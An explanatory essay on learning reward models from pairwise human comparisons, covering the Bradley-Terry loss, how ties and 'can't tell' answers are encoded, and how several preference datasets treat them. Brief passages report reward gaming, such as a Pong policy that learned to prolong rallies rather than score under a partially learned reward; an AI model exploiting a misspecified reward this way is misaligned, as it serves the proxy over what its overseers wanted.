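# Learning a reward from pairwise human preferences when labellers can answer "tie" or "can't compare"

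## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare two samples of the system's output, such as two clips of a robot moving or two answers to the same question, and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward predictor or reward model, learns from many such picks to give each sample a number, with higher numbers for the samples people prefer. The system then trains to produce outputs that get high numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the technique's fame to the release of ChatGPT, though many of its early applications were in control problems.

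The labeller, the person who compares the samples, cannot always pick a winner. Two samples may seem equally good (a "tie"), or the labeller may have no way to compare them ("can't compare"). How these answers are handled depends on how the predictor turns picks into numbers, which is easiest to follow first for pairs with a winner.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the policy chooses an action at each moment, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but some tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The designer would need a formula that computes the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces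 behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Having a person grade every step would take too long, because these systems practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment and used a predictor to estimate the reward for the rest.

### Comparing instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues asked labellers to compare clips rather than score each one out of ten, because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A scorer has to apply the same scale across hundreds of clips, and one person may give a 7 to a clip that another gives a 5.

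Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 people, each randomly given either a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so they could mark both groups the same way.

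| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
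| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no right answer, so their "errors" measure how often people disagreed with each other. Comparison did better than scoring on every task, but by only two points on taglines, the task closest to judging prose. Part of the time saved may be because the comparing group gave one answer per pair, while the scoring group gave one per item.

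Comparisons can give better estimates than scores, even though anyone who has scores can sort them, because the two kinds of answer can differ in how noisy they are (*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, 2015). People evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. However, a comparison yields only one bit per answer, while a number between 0 and 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough, and suggest checking that on a few items with known answers.

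Comparisons can also work better than exact reward totals even when human limits play no part. In one version of their experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained the predictor to match exact totals from a program with access to the true reward. Training on comparisons still worked much better on simulated robotics, probably because the totals varied so much in size that the predictor had trouble fitting them. Neither method was consistently better on Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to a narrow range.

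### The training loop of 2017

The procedure of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of predicted rewards. In the second, software cuts recordings of the policy's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and sends pairs of clips to a labeller, who takes three to five seconds to compare an average pair. In the third, the reward predictor, a neural network, trains on the answers collected so far, and the reinforcement learning algorithm uses its updated predictions.

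The first pairs come from an untrained policy, and later ones come from the policy as it learns. When the researchers instead gathered all their comparisons at the start, the predictor captured only part of the true reward, and optimising for that part led to strange behaviour. In Pong, the policy sometimes learnt to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

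To choose which pairs to show labellers, the researchers trained several predictors (three by default) on different random samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the predictors disagreed most. This rule was crude, and in their own tests it worsened performance on some tasks.

In eight simulated robotics tasks, training on a reward learned from about 700 comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. A backflip was the more telling demonstration, because the researchers had no reward formula for it. A simulated hopping robot learned it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

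### From a score gap to a probability

The 2017 predictor outputs a reward for each time step, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. Write Δ for the score gap, the first clip's score minus the second's. Training requires a forecast of the labeller's answer, and the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, derives one from the gap:

P(first preferred) = σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ))

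If two items' scores differ by 0, the一first item has a 50% chance of winning; if its score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if higher by 3, it is 95%. In the model's older form, which Lambert sets out, each item has a positive strength p and the first item wins with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). The two forms are equivalent when each strength is the exponential of the item's score. For example, scores of 1 and 0 correspond to strengths of 2.72 and 1, and 2.72/3.72 is again 73%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

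Fitting the predictor means finding scores that make the recorded answers probable. For a strict preference, an answer that names one item as better, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer. This is the cross-entropy loss:

- first item preferred: −log σ(Δ)
- second item preferred: −log σ(−Δ)

Suppose the current gap is 1. If the labeller picks the first item, the penalty is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller picks the second, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, which pushes the gap wider after the first answer and narrower after the second. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller did not choose, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a surprising answer moves the scores more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes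 this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The size of a gap therefore reflects how often people disagree. If 73 out of 100 answers on a pair favour the first item, the total penalty is lowest at a gap of about 1. If all 100 do, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, so something else has to limit the scores. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights in the network. They also assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the better clip is obvious. The forecast then becomes 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ), which never exceeds 95%.

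All this assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry curve. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that if they do, minimising the loss recovers the true choice probabilities for the pairs that people compare. Otherwise, it finds the closest probabilities that some set of scores can produce, which can still be far from the true ones. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time, all three score gaps would have to be 1, but gaps around a circle must add up to zero. If each pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and so predicts 50% for every pair.

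### Whole responses, and training without a predictor

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, training language models to continue passages in a chosen style and to summarise articles. Its labellers picked the best of four samples rather than the better of two. In the pairwise version that Lambert describes, two responses to the same prompt replace the two clips. The predictor gives one score to each complete response, whereas the 2017 predictor gave one per time step. The score gap, the curve and the loss are the same as for clips.

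*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) worked in batches. For each Reddit post, it collected summaries from the current model, an earlier version of that model and other sources, including the original reference summary. It fitted a reward model to people's choices between these summaries, then used the reward model's output as the reward for a round of reinforcement learning, after which the cycle could start again. The reward model is usually a language model itself. In the common design that Lambert describes, a small added layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into a single number.

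*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains a language model directly on preference pairs with a cross-entropy loss, without a separate reward predictor or reinforcement learning. DPO scores a response as a multiple of log(p/q), where p is the response's probability under the model being trained and q is its probability under a fixed reference model. The same Bradley-Terry curve then converts the difference between two scores into a preference probability.

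### What comparisons leave open

Every forecast depends only on Δ. A predictor that scores two responses 4 and 3 makes the same 73% forecast as one that scores them 104 and 103, because the gap is 1 in both cases, so no labeller's answer could distinguish the two predictors. The same is true for clips with the same number of steps, since adding a constant to every step raises both sums equally.

The reward has more freedom with language models, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this makes the zero point arbitrary for each prompt separately. A poem that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 3 for a different prompt. DPO uses this freedom. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts its derivation from the reward for which a given language model would be the ideal policy.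 That reward contains a term that is hard to compute but depends only on the prompt. Both responses share the term, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other and never has to be computed.

The offset in the raw scores is therefore arbitrary, and practitioners remove it before training the policy. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average score of the model's own responses to the same prompt, which makes reinforcement learning more stable. Unlike the offset, the scale affects the forecasts. Doubling every score would turn a 73% forecast into 88%, so noisy answers contain evidence about scale. Rescaling still does not harm the policy, because behaviour that maximises a reward also maximises twice that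 reward.

The offset is harmless only if the agent receives it equally often whatever it does. If an episode can end early, adding a point per step encourages the agent to prolong it and subtracting one encourages the agent to finish, although labellers comparing clips of equal length would give the same answers in both cases. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that even unlimited comparisons based on summed reward may fail to identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour when trajectories of different lengths can start from the same state. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem somewhat by luck in their 2017 experiments, because they had already made all episodes the same length to stop the way an episode ended from giving the agent clues about its task.

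### Four answers and one number

Labellers in those experiments could prefer the first clip, prefer the second, call the two equally good, or click "can't tell" if they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and left "can't tell" pairs out of the database. Datasets for language models often record even less. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual record consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

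The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes. When two items' scores differ by 1, their probabilities of being preferred are 73% and 27%. These add up to 100%, so Knox and colleagues put the probability of "no preference" at zero in models of this kind. Two equal scores can still represent a tie, but no pair of scores can represent "can't compare". Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, connect this to the axiom of completeness in decision theory, which holds that a person can always rank two options or call them equal. Preferences that break it are called incomplete. Fitting a single score to each item assumes completeness, whatever the labellers said, because one of any two numbers is larger unless they are equal. The finished predictor therefore still scores and ranks a pair that a labeller declined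 to compare, and the policy trains on those scores like any others.

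## What labellers can answer and what their answers mean

Christiano and colleagues gave the contractors who compared clips written instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, to pick the clip "in which better things happen". The contractors were to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand what was going on in a clip or found it hard to evaluate.

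Labellers needed both the "tie" and "can't tell" buttons for one of the simulated robotics tasks, in which a pendulum should point roughly upwards. The instructions told them to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. A labeller can see that two fallen pendulums are equally bad, but doesn't know whether a pendulum out of view has fallen. If one pendulum was visible and still up and the other was out of view, labellers were told to prefer the visible one.

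Other instructions made "can't tell" rarer. Atari labellers had to play the game for five minutes first, because short clips often do not show what a game is about. The instructions also asked them to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. If a clip began after the agent had died, they could treat it as average play. For several of the robots, the instructions ranked the criteria so that labellers could choose when each clip was better in a different way. For a hopping robot, moving to the right came first, and height counted only if the two clips were roughly equal on movement. A robot arm that stayed at a medium distance from its target beat one that was close for part of the clip and far away for the rest.

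The paper's method section calls the fourth answer "incomparable". That word suggests a judgement about the clips, that neither is better but they are not equal. Going by the instructions, the answer mostly meant that the labeller could not see or follow what was happening. Some labellers may also have chosen it when good and bad events in a clip were hard to weigh against each other. In the shooting game BeamRider, hitting an enemy ship was good and getting shot was very bad, but the instructions did not say how many hits made up for one loss. A labeller who saw the player's ship destroy three enemies and then explode could reasonably have found the clip hard to evaluate. The button did not record a reason, so nobody could later tell such a pair from one with a pendulum off the screen.

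### Two reasons for declining to compare

Drago and colleagues, following 1995 work by Alexis Tsoukias and Philippe Vincke, distinguish two sources of incomparable answers. The first is that the labeller is unable to judge, because of incomplete information, an ambiguous request or some irrationality. The second is a conflict between criteria that the labeller fully understands. In their example from automated driving, one trajectory may be faster and the other safer.

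Both happen with language models. Suppose someone who has never programmed sees two functions that are meant to fix the same bug. One may work and the other may not, but this labeller has no way to tell which. Now suppose a user asks whether the draft of a novel is ready to send to a literary agent. One response lists the draft's faults accurately but coldly, while the other is kind but leaves out the worst fault. A labeller can understand both responses fully and still be unwilling to call either one better, because one is more honest and the other is kinder.

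More information would help the non-programmer, who could run the code or pass the pair to a colleague, but it would do little for the labeller with the novel. That labeller also doesn't think the two responses are equally good. If they were, correcting a spelling mistake in one should make it the better response, but it's hard to believe that such a small change would settle a conflict between honesty and kindness.

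According to Drago and colleagues, practical systems treat the two cases alike and discard both. They object that a conflict answer is informative because it shows where two objectives favour different options. They also cite the economist Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that forcing people to decide when they cannot choose violates their rationality. Many interfaces for language-model data force a decision or come close to it.

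### What later datasets offer

Later projects gave their labellers different sets of answers to choose from. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset of more than 40,000 pairs of language-model responses. MultiPref, another public dataset of response pairs, has four people's judgements on each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) both use it to train reward models. On the Arena website, visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote on the responses. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 160,000 of these votes. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the rule that the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models used to choose pairs for DPO.

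| Where the pairs come from | Answers offered | Share naming no winner, where known | What happened to those answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot and Atari clips, 2017 (Christiano and colleagues) | Left, right, "tie", "can't tell" | – | Ties stayed in as half a vote each; "can't tell" pairs left the data |
| Llama 3, 2024 (quoted by Chen and colleagues) | Graded answers, including "significantly better" and "better" | – | Developers discarded pairs of similar responses |
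| MultiPref | Each response "clearly" or "slightly" better, or a tie | 26% of answers | *ResponseRank* ignores ties; *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* splits them |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | Each response "slightly better", "better" or "much better"; "neither response is valid" | – | One "neither" vote removes the pair |
| Arena, three datasets (Tang and colleagues) | Left, right, or a draw | 30–40% of votes | Rating systems move the two models' ratings closer together |

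Ties can make up a large share of labellers' answers. About a quarter of MultiPref's answers are ties, after a filter on response length, and roughly a third of Arena's votes are draws. Ties can also be less common. The corpus Webis-ArgQuality-20 contains 13,952 comparisons of written arguments, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people called a tie less often than they chose either argument.

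The two projects that used MultiPref handled the same ties differently. Suppose two of a pair's four labellers chose response A, one chose B and one called a tie. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* counts the tie as half a vote for each side, giving 2.5 votes to 1.5, or a 62.5% preference for A. *ResponseRank* draws one of the four answers at random, to imitate the usual practice of collecting a single judgement per pair. It has a one in four chance of drawing the tie, in which case the pair is dropped from training, and the same chance of drawing the vote for B and training on the minority view.

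In the vote count, A gets one vote when a labeller calls it "slightly better" or "clearly better", and half a vote when the labeller answers "tie". When a labeller is unsure whether to answer "slightly better" or "tie", their choice therefore changes A's count by half a vote.

The Llama 3 rule, as Chen and colleagues quote it, kept only pairs in which labellers had marked the chosen response as "significantly better" or "better". A pair with only a mild preference could therefore be discarded, just as a tie would be. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 models avoided close pairs at an earlier stage. They sampled several responses to a prompt and used a reward model to select the most and least preferred, so responses in the middle of the ranking were never paired.

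HelpSteer3-Preference has no "tie" option. Its labellers rate each response for overall helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, then say which is better and by how much. Under the guidelines, a difference of 0 to 1 in helpfulness counts as "slightly better", so a labeller who gives both responses a 4 must still choose one as better.

The guidelines rank helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. In their worked example, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response names the right country but gets the date and city wrong, and the other gets the date and city right but names the wrong country. The first response should win despite having more errors, because the user asked about the winner. This rule settles a conflict that might otherwise have made a labeller hesitate, so the conflict never shows up in the preference label, although the separate ratings for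 correctness and clarity may still contain signs of it.

Wang and colleagues dealt with inability to judge mostly by assigning pairs to labellers who could judge them. General labellers flagged and skipped any task that required writing or understanding non-trivial code, and the coding tasks went to people with software engineering experience. Labellers for the multilingual tasks had to be fluent in the language concerned. A skipped task did not count as a declined comparison, so a non-programmer would never answer "can't tell" about two functions.

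The remaining option, "neither response is valid", is for pairs in which both responses score 2 or less for helpfulness. It is a judgement of quality, so labellers can choose it even when they fully understand both responses. Such pairs are fairly similar to the two fallen pendulums of 2017, which counted as a tie and stayed in the training data. HelpSteer3, however, removes a pair if even one of its three to five labellers votes "neither".

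HelpSteer3 contains pairs labelled as equal, although its labellers scored each pair on a scale with no zero, from −3 (first response much better) to +3 (second much better). For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three scores that agreed best. They excluded the pair if those scores differed by more than 2 points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Three scores within 2 points of each other can disagree about the winner only if they are a mix of −1s and +1s, which averages to −1/3 or +1/3 and rounds to 0. The label "equal" therefore means that three people each slightly preferred one response but disagreed about which. Wang and colleagues published these pairs but left them out when they trained their reward models.

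### What a tie can mean

A tie on the screen in 2017 meant that two clips looked about the same "to you", the labeller, so two people can differ on whether a pair is a tie without disagreeing about what is good. The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper, whose 1967 work Chen and colleagues describe, supposed that a judge declares a tie whenever the difference between two items falls below the judge's threshold of perception. An expert with a lower threshold might name a winner for the same pair.

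Christiano and colleagues also ran experiments in which a program with access to the true reward replaced the labeller. The program reported a tie only when both clips had earned exactly the same reward. This was fairly common in Atari games where points are rare, since both clips could contain none. The program could never answer "can't tell", because it had the reward for every clip. Results with simulated labellers like this cannot show how a method handles declined comparisons.

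Arena uses votes about answers to rate the models that wrote them, and it treats a draw as evidence that two models are about equally strong, as in chess. Tang and colleagues tested that assumption by replaying the votes in order and predicting each outcome from the ratings so far. When they stopped updating the ratings after draws, the predictions got slightly better, even though the outcomes to predict still included draws. The average improvement ranged from 0.5% to 3% across four rating systems. For Elo, accuracy on a set of votes about search tools rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so having less data does not explain the gain.

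To find what draws do correlate with, they had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on questions with a difficulty of 0 and 35% more likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. They were about equally common whether the two models' ratings were close or far apart, except that they were slightly rarer in the tenth of pairs with the largest rating gaps.

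Ties can still be good labels for a reward predictor, because it scores answers rather than models. If a strong model and a weak one both give the correct capital of France, a draw is misleading about the models but accurate about their answers. Many of Arena's draws on easy questions may likewise correctly record that the two answers were equally good.

The most subjective questions, those rated 5, were more likely than others to end with a winner. This is a little surprising, since one might expect criteria to conflict most often where there is no right answer. Perhaps a voter's own taste usually settles the matter, and the conflict appears only when different voters' choices are compared. The buttons may also contribute, since a voter who can't rank two poems has no button for that and may simply pick one. Arena has also had a "both bad" vote, which could help separate draws between two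 good answers from draws between two bad ones, but Tang and colleagues treat all draws as a single outcome.

### How instructions and training change the answers

Labellers' answers depend partly on how researchers put the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, with experiments that randomly assigned people to different versions of the same labelling task. Participants compared two short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. They had all learned the same scoring rules beforehand, including the points lost for each move and gained for coins and for reaching the goal, so differences between groups could not come from different ideas of what the vehicle was meant to do.

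The researchers wanted to know whether they could steer people between two ways of judging a path. One is to add up the reward the vehicle collects within the path, as the 2017 predictor assumes people do. The other is to consider regret, the reward the vehicle gives up by not making the best available moves. The two methods can rank paths differently. A path that picks up a coin while wandering may collect more reward than one that heads for the goal without yet reaching it, but heading for the goal is the better decision.

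The table gives the change in people's answers relative to a control group. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the intervention had no effect.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show each path's summed reward or regret on the screen | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to judge by one of them | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
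| Train them on one task, then collect answers on another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No clear change |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group read "Which path do you prefer?" and the others read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The effect was small but required only a change of wording. It was also hard to control. In a follow-up, tunnels carried the vehicle to random places, and the researchers reworded the question to draw attention to where a path might lead. The answers moved significantly towards regret, which the researchers had not intended.

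Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that training people to judge by regret failed to carry over to a new task because calculating regret tired them, and participants in that group reported more trouble focusing. People trained to judge by summed reward followed that criterion more closely than the control group did, but the rewards learned from their answers led to comparatively poor behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the limits on what summed-reward comparisons can identify.

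These results need some caution because most groups had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests compare individual answers, and the 500 answers in the training experiment came from ten people who gave 50 each. If each person answers in a consistent style, those answers contain less evidence than 500 independent ones would. The experiment with information on the screen is more reliable, with about 40 people per group, but it needs the true reward, which real projects don't have.

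Given these findings, the 2017 instructions probably pushed labellers towards the summed reward that the predictor assumed. They told labellers to pick the clip in which better things happen and to decide only on events they see, which is close to asking about immediate outcomes. The Atari instructions also told labellers that they would be teaching an AI to play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to instil a norm they wanted it to have.

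These experiments measured which path people favoured. They excluded every "can't tell" answer, so they cannot show whether people asked to avoid "can't tell" instead report a tie, guess or choose carefully.

HelpSteer3 offers weaker evidence about how readily labellers commit to a preference. Labellers from one contractor, Scale AI, did the general, science and coding tasks, and their answers cluster around "better" in either direction. Labellers from another, Translated, did the multilingual tasks, and their answers cluster near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection of ChatGPT conversations called ShareGPT, may have been easy enough for different models to handle about equally well. But the coding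 prompts came from ShareGPT too, and labellers gave strong judgements on those. That favours the training explanation but doesn't settle the question, because coding and multilingual tasks differ in many other ways.

Some projects give labellers a suggested ranking as well as instructions. For Seed1.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, existing reward models ranked the responses before people compared them on a five-point scale. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) says this initial guidance was meant to save time. A labeller who would otherwise have hesitated over a pair could easily accept the suggested order, and the new reward model would then learn the existing models' ranking as if it were a human preference.

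The form of the prompt can change how often an automated judge calls a tie. Some preference datasets use a language model in place of human labellers, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* tried twelve such models on the arguments that people had compared. The small model Mistral-7B called a tie in up to 92% of comparisons when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. When the prompt contained a few worked examples instead, the model leaned towards one of the two arguments rather than a tie. Larger models called fewer ties under every prompt, but they picked the argument labelled A more often than the one labelled B.

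## How the answers are encoded and trained with cross-entropy

To train the reward predictor, Christiano and colleagues stored each of the labeller's answers as a triple consisting of the two clips and a label μ. The label divides a total weight of 1 between the clips, where μ(1) is the first clip's share and μ(2) is the second's.

| Answer | Label μ |
| --- | --- |
| First clip preferred | (1, 0) |
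| Second clip preferred | (0, 1) |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) |
| "Can't tell" | No record |

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same three labels when it combined the method with recordings of expert play. It also discarded pairs that labellers could not compare.

Since the shares add up to 1, a dataset only needs to store μ(1). The open-source library imitation stores the labels this way, and its documentation gives the usual values as "0, 1 or 0.5 (tie)". There is no separate value for "can't compare", because 0.5 already means a tie.

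Half labels have also been used for text. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a language model that answers questions by browsing the web. Its comparison data give each answer a preference score from −1 to 1. The developers used only the sign of the score, so 0 became a half label and every other score became a strict one. A score of 0.1 therefore gave the same label as a score of 1, although it is much closer to a tie.

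Other projects use only strict labels. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) follows the 2017 procedure to train a separate reward model for each user, but its labels are all 0 or 1. The usual language-model record, with one chosen and one rejected response, is equivalent to the label (1, 0) when the chosen response is listed first.

### From label to gradient

The loss for one record combines the penalties for the two strict answers, weighted by the label:

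loss = −μ(1) log σ(Δ) − μ(2) log σ(−Δ)

The total loss is the sum of the losses on all records. If a record's label is (1, 0), the second term of its loss is zero, which leaves the usual loss for a record where the labeller preferred the first item. If the label is (0.5, 0.5), each term is multiplied by one half.

To reduce the loss, the training algorithm needs its gradient, the rate at which it changes as the gap Δ grows. The gradient of −log σ(Δ) is σ(Δ) − 1, and the gradient of −log σ(−Δ) is σ(Δ). Weighting these by the label gives:

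gradient = μ(1)(σ(Δ) − 1) + μ(2)σ(Δ) = σ(Δ) − μ(1)

The gradient of the loss with respect to Δ is the predicted probability minus the label. Training increases Δ when the gradient is negative and decreases it when the gradient is positive. At Δ = 1, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.27 for a vote for the first item, 0.73 for a vote for the second, and 0.23 for a tie. The tie therefore decreases Δ, as a vote for the second item does, but its gradient is less than a third as large.

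For video clips, Δ is a difference between two sums, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to the predicted reward at every time step in a clip. After a tie between two 25-step Atari clips with a gap of 1, the loss pushes down the predicted reward at every step of the first clip and pushes it up at every step of the second, even if a single moment caused the gap. The network can learn which moments matter only by training on many pairs.

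A "can't tell" answer is not recorded, so it contributes no gradient, however far apart the two scores are. A label of (0, 0) would have the same effect, because both terms of the loss would be zero. The half label used for a tie gives zero gradient only when the two scores are equal, and otherwise pushes them together. It would be a poor substitute for "can't tell", because it would train the predictor to give equal scores to two items that nobody had called equal.

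### The loss of a tie

The loss for a half label simplifies to a single term:

tie loss = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

= ½ log[(1 + exp(−Δ))(1 + exp(Δ))]

= ½ log[2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ)]

= log[exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2)]

= log(2 cosh(Δ/2))

The fourth line follows because the expression in brackets on the third line is the square of exp(Δ/2) + exp(−Δ/2). The last line uses the definition of the hyperbolic cosine, cosh(x) = (exp(x) + exp(−x))/2.

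The tie loss is the same for a score gap Δ of 1 as for a gap of −1, since a tie favours neither item. Its minimum is log 2, or 0.693, at Δ = 0. It rises to 0.81 at a gap of 1 and 1.55 at a gap of 3, and at wide gaps it increases by about 0.5 per unit. Close to zero it is roughly 0.693 + Δ²/8, so the loss at a gap of 0.2 is only 0.005 above the minimum. Training on ties therefore pulls large gaps toward zero much more strongly than small ones.

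The cross-entropy loss on a tie is at least 0.693, because the Bradley-Terry model fits a tie best when it gives each item a 50% chance of winning. Models with a separate probability for ties, such as those Chen and colleagues adapted for DPO, can reach a lower loss on ties.

### The floor under the training loss

The loss on a strict answer can fall almost to zero as the gap widens in the right direction, but the loss on a tie is always at least log 2, or about 0.693. The average loss over a dataset therefore cannot fall below 0.693 times the share of ties, which is about 0.17 if a quarter of the labels are ties. Ibarz and colleagues call this minimum the average label entropy. Entropy here measures how evenly a label is divided, and it is zero for a strict answer and log 2 for a tie.

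Ibarz and colleagues plotted the training loss of their reward model against this floor for nine Atari games. In most of their experiments, a program with access to the game's score did the labelling. The floors differed greatly between games and changed during training as more labels came in. They were high for Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and the program therefore reported many ties. Christiano and colleagues, who did not use those two games, say that ties never made up a large majority of their data.

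In Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge, BeamRider and Breakout, the loss stayed fairly close to the floor. In Hero, Q*bert and Seaquest, it was 50% to 100% above it. The fit appeared to be worst in the racing game Enduro, where the loss was more than four times the floor. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so two almost identical clips can differ by one point, and the program then labelled one as strictly better. The reward model did not learn these tiny differences, but it learned the important events, such as crashes, and its predicted reward was highly correlated with the game's score. The agents trained on it played better than humans in every version of the experiment.

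These ratios are hard to compare between games because the floors differ. A predictor that gives every clip the same score predicts 50% for every pair, so its loss is 0.693 whatever the labels are. That loss is only 11% above the floor of 0.62 if 90% of the labels are ties, but ten times the floor of 0.07 if 10% are. So a loss close to the floor in Montezuma's Revenge is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, and a loss far above the floor in Enduro is less worrying. Subtracting the floor from the loss would give a fairer comparison than dividing the loss by the floor.

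Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, got this useless predictor when they trained two small language models as reward models on data in which every pair was a tie. Both finished with a loss of 0.6931, and neither ranked held-out pairs better than chance. The easiest way to fit only ties is to give every response the same score.

The floor may also interfere with the usual checks for overfitting. Ibarz and colleagues set aside some of their labels for validation and increased the penalty on large network weights when the validation loss was more than 50% above the training loss. Suppose the validation loss is 0.2 above the training loss. If the training loss is 0.1, the validation loss is three times as large and the penalty increases. If many ties have raised the training loss to 0.65, the validation loss is only 31% higher and the penalty stays the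 same, although the predictor is overfitting by the same amount. Ibarz and colleagues do not report this as a problem, but it would be worth checking in any dataset with many ties.

### Ten answers on one pair

Suppose ten people compare the same two responses. Six prefer the first, two prefer the second and two call a tie. With half labels, the first response gets 6 + 1 = 7 votes and the second gets 2 + 1 = 3. The total gradient is 10σ(Δ) − 7, which is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.70. The fitted gap is therefore log(0.70/0.30), or 0.85.

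If the researchers drop the ties, the count is six to two. The fitted probability rises to 0.75, and the gap between the scores rises to log 3, or about 1.10. The predictor learns a stronger preference from the same ten people because the two who saw no difference between the responses no longer narrow the gap.

The lowest possible average loss in this example is 0.61 per answer, well above the floor of 0.14 set by the two ties in ten answers. Most of the difference comes from disagreement, because no single gap can fit both the six people who preferred the first response and the two who preferred the second. In practice each pair usually gets only one answer, and the same kind of disagreement arises between answers about similar pairs.

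The loss also depends only on the total votes. Ten ties give each response five votes, and so does a five-five split among ten people with strict preferences. Written out, the two losses are identical at every gap:

ten ties: 10 × [−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)]

five-five split: −5 log σ(Δ) − 5 log σ(−Δ)

If ten labellers compare two translations that differ by a comma, all ten might answer "tie". If they compare a bland reply with a joke that half of readers find funny and half find offensive, five might prefer each. The predictor would learn a reward gap of zero in both cases, even though the joke would offend half its readers and either translation would bother nobody.

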